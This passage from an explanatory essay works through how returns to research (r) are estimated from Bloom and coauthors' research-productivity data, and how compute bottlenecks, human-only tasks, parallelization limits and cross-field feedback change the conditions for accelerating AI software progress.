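Even so, the figure is above 1 exactly when r is above 1, because both are true only when β is smaller than λ. When β equals λ, progress in the loop is exponential. Effort, cumulative research and the software level all grow at the same rate, so every way of counting gives 1. Away from this threshold, if λ is below 1, the figure lies between r and 1.

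Someone who measured an automated loop's cumulative research would therefore correctly judge whether progress accelerates but underestimate how strongly. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, each doubling takes 84% as long as the one before, but using the cumulative figure of 1.33 in place of r in the doubling-time formula would give 92%.

The error can be much larger when automation begins and research effort jumps. Suppose human research effort has doubled every year for a long time in the field with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.625. Cumulative research then equals about 1.44 years of work at the current rate. If AI systems now replace the humans and supply 100 times as much effort, all from additional copies, they double cumulative research in just over five days.

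With λ = 0.5, a hundred times the effort makes progress only ten times as fast. According to the integrated equation, software takes about 44 days to improve by 74% if the AI workforce stays at its new size. A forecaster who applied r = 0.8 to cumulative research would wrongly expect that improvement in those five days. Davidson and Houlden avoid this mistake by estimating the initial speed-up separately, then using r and p to work out how the pace changes with each further doubling of software.

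## How does the decline in research productivity measured by Bloom and coauthors convert into r?

The best-known data on declining research productivity come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper compares growth with research effort in the US economy and in several individual technologies, and finds that research productivity fell almost everywhere, often by half in ten or fifteen years. Research productivity has fallen faster for computer chips than for the economy as a whole, yet chips have a much higher r, so a faster decline does not imply a lower r.

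### How the authors measured research productivity

Bloom and coauthors define research productivity as the growth rate of A divided by research effort, so it measures proportional rather than absolute gains. If 100 researchers raise crop yields by 2% in a year, and it later takes 200 researchers to do the same, research productivity has halved. In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) say that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

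Usually the only available measure of research effort is spending, so Bloom and coauthors divide spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers. A company that spends $10 million when such people earn $50,000 has 200 effective researchers, and it still has 200 if spending and earnings both double. Without this correction, research productivity would seem to fall simply because economic growth raises researchers' wages.

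For the whole economy, A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. Spending is investment in "intellectual property products" in the US national accounts. This is mostly research and development, but also includes software, music, books and films. From the 1930s to the early 2000s, the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while TFP growth fell by somewhat less than half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year (the paper's summary table gives 5.3%).

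For computer chips, A is the number of transistors on a chip. This number has doubled about every two years (Moore's law), which means continuous growth of about 35% a year. Bloom and coauthors treat that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. They added up the relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers, and found that research effort had risen 18-fold. Research productivity must then have fallen by the same factor, or 6.8% a year.

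For crops, A is the yield per acre of corn, soybeans, cotton or wheat on US farms between 1969 and 2009. Yields grew by roughly 1.5% a year. Bloom and coauthors measured effort both as research on seeds alone and as research on seeds plus crop protection, such as pesticides. For corn, research productivity fell by 9.9% a year with the first measure and 6.2% with the second.

Medicine needed different measures, one of which is the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year. Approvals per effective researcher fell by 3.5% a year between 1970 and 2015. For cancer and heart disease, output is the years of life saved by falling death rates, and effort is the number of publications about the disease, counting either all of them or only those about clinical trials. Research productivity for breast cancer fell by 6.8% a year using all publications and by 10.1%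 using only those about trials. For all cancers together, the figures are 0.6% and 5.1%. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive afterwards, so ideas in a field can get easier to find before they get harder.

Bloom and coauthors also studied publicly traded US companies, using growth in sales, employment or market value as output. Among 469 companies with sales data for three decades, research productivity fell by an average of 11.1% a year, and fewer than 5% had roughly constant research productivity. *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (Boeing and Hünermund, 2020) found declines in company data from China and Germany too.

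### From a decline rate to r

Dividing the growth-rate form of the idea production function by effort gives research productivity:

g_A/E = θ·E^(λ−1)·A^(−β)

Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1. The factor containing E then disappears, leaving θ·A^(−β). Each 1% rise in A lowers this by β%, so research productivity falls at the rate β·g_A. Rearranging gives

β = (decline rate of research productivity)/g_A

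and, since λ is 1,

r = 1/β = g_A/(decline rate of research productivity)

To calculate r, we therefore need to know how fast research productivity fell and how fast A grew over the same period. For chips, β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2, and r is about 5. For the US economy, TFP grew by about 1.5% a year, so β is 5.1/1.5, or 3.4, and r is about 0.29. The decline rates are similar, but the values of r differ by a factor of about 17.

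Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity for chips halved about four times, while the number of transistors doubled more than 21 times. Research productivity in the US economy halved between five and six times, while TFP doubled only about one and a half times. So each doubling of transistor numbers made chip research about 13% less productive, whereas each doubling of TFP made research in the US economy about 90% less productive.

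Chip research looks so unproductive today because companies expanded it so much. When A grows at a constant rate, research productivity has to fall as fast as effort rises in any field, so the decline rate mainly reflects how quickly people increased their research. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept spending more on chips because demand for computing grew so fast that the improvements were worth the rising cost. In a field where β is 3.4, the same increase in effort would have produced far less progress.

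The next table gives their estimates of β, with r calculated as 1/β.

| Field and measure | Annual decline in research productivity | β, if λ = 1 | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 5.3% | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Moore's law | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn, seeds only | 9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 6.2% | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| Soybeans, seeds only | 7.3% | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | 4.4% | 3.8 | 0.26 |
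| Wheat, seeds only | 6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 3.3% | 3.7 | 0.27 |
| Cotton, seeds only | 3.4% | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | −1.3% (a rise) | −0.9 | none |
| Companies, by sales | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Companies, by sales per employee | 4.5% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Companies, by market value | 9.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Companies, by employment | 14.5% | 1.8 | 0.56 |

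The two sales measures have the same β, although research productivity fell more than twice as fast with one as with the other. The company figures deserve less weight than the rest. A company's sales can grow because it takes customers from a competitor, and that growth doesn't help estimate how hard ideas are to find. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a company's output measure shrank, which raises average growth.

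The conversion fails for cotton when we use the broader measure of effort. Research productivity rose by that measure, so β is negative, which favours acceleration. Yet calculating 1/β would give an r of about −1.1, which looks like a very low return. The condition r > 1 applies only if β is positive, so here we have to compare λ and β directly.

The table has no figures for medicine because Bloom and coauthors don't estimate β for it. They measured medical progress in absolute units, such as years of life saved, because life expectancy in the United States has risen by a fairly steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950 rather than by a steady percentage. However, β describes the difficulty of proportional improvements.

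Even for exponential growth, r depends on how we define A. Suppose that a chip's usefulness for some task rises with the square root of its number of transistors. Usefulness then doubles half as often as the transistor count, so r for usefulness is 2.5 instead of 5, even though the research is the same. A commentary on the working paper, Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, asks why proportional growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues call their own definition of an idea convenient. Proportional growth is the right benchmark for the feedback loop, but transistor counts and corn yields don't measure what goes back into research in that loop.

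Erdil and colleagues write that Bloom and his coauthors call the ratio λ/β the "returns to research effort". The name probably came later, since neither the working paper's derivation nor the published article's abstract uses it. The working paper uses the term "research productivity" and calls β "the extent of diminishing returns". With λ equal to 1, the ratio didn't need a separate name. The difference in wording matters because "research productivity" falls over time in these data, while r is a constant in the model.

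### If λ is below 1

Choosing λ = 1 means assuming that researchers never duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues give three reasons for the choice. Their measure of effort already accounts for one source of diminishing returns, because less talented researchers earn less and so add less to spending. Duplication may also be a smaller problem when research grows gradually than when it doubles within a year. Finally, economists don't agree on the right value of λ, which could exceed 1 if researchers benefit from having more colleagues. Bloom and colleagues add that research productivity would still decline with a lower λ, though by a different amount.

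If the true λ is below 1, measured research productivity falls for two reasons. Ideas get harder to find as A rises, and the growing number of researchers causes more duplication. From the equation for g_A/E, the total rate of decline is

(1−λ)·g_E + β·g_A

On a balanced growth path, β·g_A equals λ·g_E, so the two terms in the decline of research productivity add up to g_E. Dividing by g_A, as Bloom and coauthors do, gives g_E/g_A, which equals β/λ. Assuming that λ is 1 when it is lower therefore overstates β, but the inverse of that estimate is still the correct r, λ/β.

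Suppose research effort grows by 5% a year and A by 1.6%, which makes r 0.32. Research productivity falls by 5% a year. If λ is 1, the whole decline comes from ideas getting harder to find, and β is about 3.1. If λ is 0.5, half of the decline comes from duplication, and β is about 1.56. Both pairs of values give an r of 0.32.

Combining the β of 3.1 with a λ of 0.5 from another source would give an r of 0.16, half the correct value, because duplication has already raised the 3.1 and would now lower the numerator as well. This mistake would be easy to make, since other economists estimate λ separately. For example, Erdil and colleagues mention Tiago Sequeira and Pedro Neves's review of many studies, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs. Anyone who wants to use such a λ with the table above would first need to multiply each β by it, which leaves r unchanged.

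Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2018) point out in slides on the paper that statements about how often research must double to keep growth constant don't depend on λ. In the US economy, research has to double about every 13 years. TFP rises by about a fifth in that time, which is 0.28 of a doubling. This is r again, apart from rounding, calculated without λ or β.

The result is exact only on a balanced growth path, and the US economy has not quite been on one, because TFP growth has slowed. In the working paper's data, effort rose by 4.3% a year while research productivity fell by 5.1%. The 0.8-point difference is the annual decline in the growth rate itself. With λ = 1, r is 1.5/5.1, or 0.29. With λ = 0.5, duplication accounts for 2.15 points of the decline in research productivity. The remaining 2.95 points make β about 1.97, so r is 0.25. The change from 0.29 to 0.25 is modest, and much smaller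 than the error from counting duplication twice, which would give 0.15.

### Estimates of r for the US economy

Erdil and colleagues report a β of about 3.1 for the economy from the published article by Bloom and coauthors, compared with 3.4 in the working paper. Its inverse, 0.32, is the value of r that later work on AI and economic growth usually cites. Erdil and colleagues also calculate r in two other ways, using Bloom and coauthors' annual data for 1948 to 2014.

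One was to divide the growth rates. TFP grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which gives an r of 0.27.

The other approach was to add random fluctuations to the idea production function and fit it to the data. The basic equation allows A only to rise, so it can't explain why TFP sometimes falls, as it did in the United States between 1976 and 1983. Erdil and colleagues looked for the values of λ and β that make the observed history most probable. They found λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, so r is about 0.25.

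Neither exponent is well determined, with standard errors of roughly 0.8 for λ and 2.5 for β. TFP and research effort rose so steadily together (correlation 0.974) that their effects are nearly impossible to separate. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately.

The ratio r is much better determined than λ or β alone, because a high estimate of λ usually came with a high estimate of β. Erdil and colleagues fitted the model 100 times to resampled data to see how much their results depend on chance. Six of the fits had a negative λ, which would mean that additional research slows progress. Among the other 94, the median r was 0.251, with a standard error of 0.056.

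All three estimates are far below 1. By the growth-rate method, r would be 1 if research effort had grown by 1.41% a year instead of 5.15%. Using 0.25 instead of 0.32 matters more in the economy-wide loop, where it raises the threshold for α, the elasticity of output with respect to capital, from 0.68 to 0.75.

### The approximation behind the published β

Erdil and colleagues object on technical grounds to how Bloom and his coauthors calculated β. Strictly, the formula needs the growth rate of A at two moments. Because yearly growth is noisy, Bloom and his coauthors instead used average growth over a decade at each end of the period. But A rises during each decade, so ideas are harder to find at the end of the decade than at the beginning, and the formula does not account for this.

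The errors at the two ends cancel if A grows equally fast in the first and last decades. If it grows faster in the first, the calculated β is slightly too low. For example, if TFP triples over the whole period and its logarithm rises by 0.18 in the first decade and 0.10 in the last, β is about 4% too low according to Erdil and colleagues' correction formula. Correcting it would lower an r of 0.32 to 0.31. Erdil and colleagues estimate that the error in the US figure is only a few percent. They advise against ever using the method, since better ones need no more data, but they agree that it gave good results in this case.

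### Did the authors measure the right research?

The choice of input measure is a more serious problem. Alexey Guzey and coauthors argued in 2021 that the findings don't hold under other reasonable measures, especially for Moore's law. Erdil and colleagues think most of these criticisms also apply to the economy-wide figures.

The working paper checks its result for chips using different counts of research, and the resulting estimates of r vary by almost a factor of three. Counting only the part of each company's research that its patents suggest was about semiconductors gives an 8-fold fall in research productivity. A broader count, which includes all the research of specialised chip companies, gives a 26-fold fall. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, but this is a poor measure because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. With growth of 35% a year, these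 falls convert to values for r of about 7.3, 4.6 and 2.6, all above 1.

Bui (2025), in slides on the published article, also titled *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, summarises Bloom and coauthors' general reply. Measured effort doubles every 10 to 15 years in most of the cases, so research productivity could have stayed constant only if the true growth rate of A had doubled just as often. Underestimating growth by a fixed amount every year couldn't hide such an acceleration. Bloom and coauthors also counted scientists instead of spending in US manufacturing companies, which requires no wage correction, and found a similar decline in research productivity of 6% a year.

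This reply is convincing on the question Bloom and coauthors asked, whether research productivity is constant, but it is less helpful for estimating r. If true research effort in the US economy had grown at half the measured rate, research productivity would still have fallen, but r would be 0.55 instead of 0.27. Missing an input could have such an effect if that input grew more slowly than the ones they counted. Foreign research is an obvious candidate, since American companies use foreign ideas and the US spending data don't include the cost of finding them. But if foreign research grew faster than American research, the true r would be lower.

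### Does research effort affect TFP at all?

Erdil and colleagues also tested whether research effort affected TFP in the US data. They could not reject λ = 0, which would mean that progress does not depend on effort. Their main test gave a p-value of 0.13, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur about 13% of the time if effort had no effect. The resampled fits gave a p-value of about 0.06. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes growth in the number of researchers drove US productivity must have reasons outside these data.

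That is a fair criticism of the data, but it is only weak evidence that λ is 0. When two series both rise steadily for decades, even a strong effect of one on the other is hard to detect, and the best estimate of λ was 1.33. We also have good independent reasons to think research raises productivity, since it produced many of the technologies behind economic growth. If we accept that λ is well above 0, the estimate of r becomes fairly precise again. If λ were 0 and β positive, r would be 0, which is even further below the threshold.

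A more worrying possibility is that some kind of research does drive TFP, but the national accounts measure it badly. We would expect a weak statistical connection if the spending data included a lot of activity that has little to do with productivity, such as making films. In that case, r for the research that matters could be higher or lower than 0.25, and we couldn't use the standard error of 0.056 to judge by how much. This is why Erdil and colleagues think their result strengthens Guzey's objection.

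Research productivity could also have fallen for reasons other than ideas getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may have moved towards "defensive" research, which protects their market position without improving their products much. In the 2018 slides, they add regulation as a possible cause. Both would lower measured research productivity without raising the true β, so the calculation would overestimate β and underestimate r.

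Bloom and coauthors could also only study fields with matching data on research and results. They gave up on several technologies because they couldn't measure the research, and the 2018 slides list solar panels, the cost of sequencing a human genome, the speed of aircraft and the price of light among them. Light, for example, became cheaper because of research on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they didn't know how to add all of this up. Sequencing and solar panels improved quickly, so the table may leave out some fields with a high r. We can't tell from fast progress alone, because r also depends on how fast the research grew, which they couldn't measure.

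## How does the condition change when research also needs compute, human work or other sectors?

In the derivation of r > 1, AI labour was the only thing research needed. Real AI research also uses computing power for experiments, includes tasks that AI systems can't yet do, and depends on progress in other fields, such as chip design. Four models add these complications to the idea production function. Each replaces research effort, E, with a broader research input, R:

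dA/dt = θ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

Whether progress accelerates now depends on how strongly R responds to better software. Let ε (epsilon) be the percentage by which R rises when A rises by 1%. It takes the place of η in the condition r·η > 1, so the quantity that must exceed 1 is

λε/β

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a general rule for more complicated loops. Each route by which A affects dA/dt contributes the product of the elasticities along it, and progress accelerates if these contributions add up to more than 1. Here the total is 1 − β + λε. Bottlenecks reduce ε, links to other fields increase it, and ε can change as software improves.

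### Experiments on a fixed amount of compute

Davidson and Houlden combine labour with compute for experiments, C:

R = E^α·C^(1−α)

This is a Cobb-Douglas function, in which the exponent α is the elasticity of research input R with respect to labour. (In the economy-wide loop, α was the elasticity of output with respect to capital.) Doubling both inputs doubles R, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 2^α.

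With hardware fixed, C stays constant while AI labour grows in proportion to A. R then grows in proportion to A^α, so ε equals α, and progress accelerates if

λα/β > 1

Davidson and Houlden write this ratio as r_cog. They assume that labour and experiments each account for half of software progress, which makes α 0.5, so λ/β has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. Their median values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25 give a λ/β of 2.4 and an r_cog of 1.2, so progress accelerates only slightly. Each doubling of software takes 97% as long as the one before (2^(β−λα)), compared with 78% if research needed no experiments.

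If β were 0.5 instead of 0.25, r_cog would be 0.6 and each doubling would take 15% longer than the last. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on β. But 0.25 is only the value that fits Davidson and Houlden's estimates of r_cog and λα, so citing it as further evidence that r_cog is above 1 would be circular.

The condition also assumes that better software doesn't make experiments cheaper. It might, for example by letting researchers train a test model of the same ability with less compute. Suppose each 1% rise in A lets the same hardware run δ% more useful experiments. Then

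ε = α + (1−α)·δ

If δ is 1, ε is 1 too, and the condition is again λ/β > 1. In the example with β = 0.5, progress accelerates if δ is above two thirds. δ is hard to estimate. Reducing the compute needed for training helps a lot if small test models are informative, and much less if researchers have to test their ideas at the scale of the largest models, which use as much compute as the developer can spare.

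### How r falls as software approaches its limit

With constant exponents and r_cog above 1, software would improve without limit. Davidson and Houlden prevent this by lowering r_cog by the same amount each time software doubles, so that it reaches 0 when software can't improve any further. If r_cog starts at r_0 and the ceiling is N doublings away, its value after n doublings is

r_0·(1 − n/N)

Progress speeds up until r_cog falls to 1, which takes N·(1 − 1/r_0) doublings, where r_0 is the starting value of r_cog and N is the number of doublings to the ceiling. For example, the ceiling might be 36 doublings away, a roughly 70-billion-fold improvement. If r_cog starts at 1.2, it reaches 1 after six doublings. Software is then 64 times better than at the start, but progress is only about 14% faster. If r_cog starts at 2.4, progress speeds up for 21 doublings, by which point it is more than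 five times as fast as at the start.

The model keeps λα constant, so a fall in r_cog means a rise in β. β starts at 0.25 and reaches 0.5 after 18 of the 36 doublings. Under Davidson and Houlden's median values, r_cog would therefore also be 0.6 when software is halfway to the ceiling, counted in doublings.

They guess that the ceiling is 6 to 16 factors of ten above the first AI system that can fully automate AI research. Part of this range comes from comparing AI training with human learning. Training such a system is supposed to take about 10^28 operations, while a human lifetime of learning takes an estimated 10^24. The rest comes from ways to learn more efficiently than humans do, such as using better data. They call the distance to the ceiling a "massive remaining uncertainty".

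The steady decline in r_cog is also a guess, which they say "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might drop much earlier if large gains require experiments that are too big for the available hardware. Returns might also stay near their present level until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling. In that case, the pace of progress in the example that starts at 1.2 would roughly triple before slowing, instead of rising by 14%.

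### When labour is a poor substitute for compute

In a Cobb-Douglas function, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu drop this assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They use the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company will use σ% more compute per researcher. Cobb-Douglas is the case σ = 1. The inputs are good substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. If they are complements, the company keeps close to its old mix even when one input becomes much more expensive.

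One can argue that researchers and compute are substitutes in AI research, or that they are complements. Extra researchers can save compute by designing experiments more carefully, choosing the most promising ones and running them at a small scale. But they still have to test their ideas eventually, and some tests take a lot of compute.

The general formula is

R = (α·E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)·C^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

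where α is the weight on labour, which Whitfill and Wu write as 1 − γ. If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. That leaves only the compute term, and R can never exceed (1−α)^(σ/(σ−1))·C.

With σ = 0.5, for example, the formula becomes R = 1/(α/E + (1−α)/C). If α is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, R also starts at 1, and extra labour alone cannot raise it above 2. The table shows R for three values of σ as AI labour grows and compute stays at 1, with ε in brackets.

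| AI labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.50) | 1 (0.50) | 1 (0.50) |
| 10 | 1.8 (0.09) | 3.2 (0.50) | 4.3 (0.76) |
| 100 | 1.98 (0.01) | 10 (0.50) | 30 (0.91) |

As labour grows, ε approaches 0 if σ is below 1, stays at α if σ is 1, and approaches 1 if σ is above 1. The conditions for an explosion are therefore:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition | In Jones's notation |
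|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ/β > 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | λα/β > 1 | φ + αλ > 1 |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 | φ > 1 |

When σ is below 1, research input eventually stops growing, so progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

These conditions describe what happens after software has improved a great deal. Before that, a σ slightly below 1 makes little difference. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, progress accelerates as long as ε is above 0.42, and in the table ε starts at 0.5. If σ is 0.5, acceleration ends once AI labour has grown by 40%. If σ is 0.9, it lasts until AI labour has grown about 21-fold. If σ is 0.99, it lasts until AI labour has grown about 300 trillion-fold, which is probably beyond any physical limit on software. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's more general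 point that how long a software-only acceleration can last depends on how strongly experiments and insight complement each other.

However, automation itself would use up some of this room. In Davidson and Houlden's example of 30 fast-thinking copies per researcher, labour rises 900-fold. With σ at 0.9, that increase alone lowers ε from 0.5 to 0.32. Research would speed up a lot when the AI researchers started work, but progress would then slow.

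Moving compute from running AI researchers to running experiments doesn't remove the limit, because a developer's total hardware is fixed. Reducing the compute each experiment needs would help more. If σ is below 1 and both inputs grow, R eventually grows only as fast as the slower one. So if each 1% rise in A allows δ% more experiments, and δ is below 1, the condition becomes λδ/β > 1. This is stricter than λ/β > 1, but it doesn't require ideas to get easier to find.

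Other inputs could limit research in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues mention human labour, training data and training compute. They also cite evidence that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the data they have, which would make a data shortage matter less.

### Two estimates of σ that disagree

When Epoch AI discussed the problem, it knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, and used a study of labour and capital in manufacturing as one example of complementary inputs. Whitfill and Wu later estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. If the companies minimise their costs, the logarithm of compute per employee should rise linearly with the logarithm of wages relative to compute prices, with a slope equal to σ.

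Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and companies used much more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and labour look like good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then change the input from raw compute to the number of experiments that a company can run near the scale of its largest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more compute, so its cost has risen faster than wages even though compute has become cheaper. With this change, they estimate σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

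They repeated both calculations with different data and methods:

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to isolate price effects | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The two versions disagree in every row. Whitfill and Wu describe the results with raw compute as qualitatively similar to each other, but 0.89 is below 1 and the rest are above it, and the condition for an explosion changes at 1. The 0.89 estimate has a standard error of 0.10, so the true value could be above or below 1. The estimate for 2020 onwards, with a standard error of 0.67, is also too imprecise to show which side of 1 the true value is on.

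The data on research compute are weak because they rest on one news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the two inputs in the second version, never changed. Because research compute is then always a third of training compute, training compute appears on both sides of the second regression. This helps explain why that regression accounts for 98% of the variation in the data, so its close fit is no reason to prefer it.

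The version with raw compute doesn't have this problem, but controlling for training compute changes its estimate completely, which shouldn't happen if that version is correct. Both versions also rely on headcounts that mix researchers with other staff, and on wages that Whitfill and Wu often had to infer from sources such as job advertisements. They urge caution, and it seems best to treat σ as unknown.

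Even a good estimate from these companies would describe human researchers, and AI researchers might replace experiments more easily, for example by predicting from small experiments what will work in large ones. Whitfill and Wu allow for such extrapolation but treat its quality as fixed. If extrapolation improved with A, each unit of hardware would support more useful experiments, as with a positive δ.

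### Tasks that only humans can do

The conditions so far apply once AI can do all the cognitive work in research. Tadepalli asks whether progress could accelerate while people still do some of it. In this model, research consists of a large number of tasks, and AI can do some of them. The number of human researchers and the amount of hardware are fixed. A is now the general level of AI technology, and it affects research in two ways:

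- Efficiency, the work that a unit of compute yields on tasks AI can do, is proportional to A^η.
- The share of tasks that only humans can do is A^(−μ), where μ is the Greek letter mu. A 1% rise in A shrinks this share by μ%.

The research tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution between 0 and 1. Tadepalli calls this elasticity σ, but Whitfill and Wu use σ for the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute.

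Two limits on research input follow. The first is the total supply of labour. If L is human labour and X is AI labour, R can't exceed L + X, and X grows in proportion to A^η. The other limit comes from the human-only tasks. With unlimited AI labour, all the people would work on the tasks that AI can't do, and research input would be

L·(human-only share)^(−1/(1−σ)) = L·A^(μ/(1−σ))

If σ is 0.5, halving the human-only share quadruples this limit, because people have half as many tasks to do and each task has twice as many people working on it. If σ is 0, research moves at the pace of its slowest task, so halving the share only doubles the limit.

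In the long run, R grows as fast as the limit that grows more slowly, so ε is the smaller of η and μ/(1−σ). Putting each into λε/β gives

r_E = λη/β

r_C = λμ/((1−σ)·β)

Tadepalli calls these the efficiency returns and the capability returns, and proves that progress keeps accelerating if and only if both are above 1. The next table shows why high returns of one kind can't make up for low returns of the other. In each row, λ and β are 1 and σ is 0.5, so research input has to rise tenfold to keep growth steady when A rises tenfold.

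| η | μ | r_E | r_C | Rise in AI labour | Rise in the human-task limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 16-fold | 6.3-fold | Slows |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 6.3-fold | 40-fold | Slows |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 16-fold | 40-fold | Accelerates |

With η = 1.2 and μ = 0.4, there is plenty of AI labour, but people can't keep up with their share of the work. This is the Baumol effect, where productivity rises quickly in most tasks and the remaining tasks determine the overall pace. With η = 0.8 and μ = 0.8, AI takes over tasks quickly, but the AI workforce grows too slowly to do them all. Automating more tasks then mostly divides the same hardware among more of them.

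The human-only share, A^(−μ), shrinks but never reaches zero, so this model never assumes full automation. With μ = 0.8, a thousandfold rise in A from 1 still leaves people with 0.4% of the tasks. Progress can still accelerate because a fixed number of people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Whether it does depends on how quickly the human-only share shrinks, which Tadepalli argues researchers can estimate today, long before AI can do everything. The same paper's calibration puts r_E barely above 1 and r_C well above 1.

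Tadepalli warns that the model is unsuited to fully automated AI research. Human-only tasks would then no longer limit progress, and only r_E would matter, which equals λ/β if η is 1. The condition also describes only the long run. While AI labour is still scarce, fast efficiency gains can speed up progress for a time even if r_C is below 1.

In this model, quantity can still replace quality within each task, so an AI system that chooses research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient.

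The model also leaves out compute for experiments. Following Davidson and Houlden, we can add it by raising the combined output of humans and AI to the power α and holding experiment compute fixed. This multiplies both r_E and r_C by α. With α = 0.5, each would have to exceed 2 before this multiplication for progress to accelerate, so a model with only one of these bottlenecks probably overstates how easily progress accelerates.

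### Limits on working in parallel

All these models treat λ as constant, which means that doubling research input speeds up progress by the same factor whether there are a thousand researchers or a billion. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that this can't be right. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. AI training runs also contain steps that must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would have to coordinate their work.

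Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", the tools that divide up and coordinate research, such as software for managing teams of AI agents. Research input is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort these tools can put to use at once. If the tools improve at least as fast as available effort grows, the usual condition is unchanged. If they improve more slowly, an explosion may still happen but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

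Suppose the amount of effort that researchers can use at once grows in proportion to A^κ (kappa), with κ below 1. Then ε eventually equals κ, and progress accelerates if λκ/β is above 1. This means λ/β must still be above 1, but that is no longer enough. If λ/β is 1.5, for example, κ must also be above two thirds. According to Trammell, hardly anyone has studied how fast these tools improve.

### Links to other fields and the wider economy

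Bottlenecks raise the value that λ/β has to reach, while feedback from outside software research lowers it. In their 2026 paper on innovation networks, Davidson and colleagues study many linked research fields, where progress or automation in one makes research in others more productive. They also include an economic loop like the one in Erdil and colleagues' example. They find that growth becomes explosive (faster than exponential) if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas.

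A case with two fields, software and chips, shows how such loops combine. Let A be the software level and B the computing power that a given amount of money buys. AI does all the research in both fields, spending on chips is constant, and developers replace old chips as better ones appear. AI labour is then proportional to A·B. On a balanced growth path, each field follows the usual formula, with research effort growing at g_A + g_B:

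g_A = r_A·(g_A + g_B)

g_B = r_B·(g_A + g_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the values of λ/β in the two fields. Adding the equations and dividing by g_A + g_B gives the borderline case, r_A + r_B = 1. Growth accelerates if the sum is above 1. For example, if software has r_A = 0.7 and chips have r_B = 0.5, progress in each would slow down if it fed back only into its own field, but the two accelerate together because the sum is 1.2.

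Even a little automation in the second field can matter. Suppose AI contributes so little to chip research that 1% more AI labour raises research effort there by only 0.05%. The condition becomes

r_A + 0.05·r_B > 1

If r_B is 5, as Bloom and his coauthors' transistor counts imply, software needs an r_A of only 0.75. This value of r_B may be too high, because transistor counts are a poor measure of useful AI work. Still, the calculation helps explain why, in a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years.

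The economic loop lowers the threshold too. Suppose each 1% improvement in software eventually leads developers to own ψ% (psi) more hardware. AI labour then rises by 1 + ψ percent, and the condition for software is

r_A·(1 + ψ) > 1

With ψ = 0.25, r_A has to exceed only 0.8. Both kinds of feedback can take years to have an effect, because companies have to design new chips, manufacture them and install them in data centres. Software can improve much faster, so hardware is close to fixed in the short run.

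If hardware is completely fixed, better chip designs don't add computing power, so r_B drops out. Higher revenue can't be used to buy more chips, so ψ is 0. The condition then reduces to r_A > 1, which is the original λ/β > 1.

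## Where does r appear in published takeoff models?

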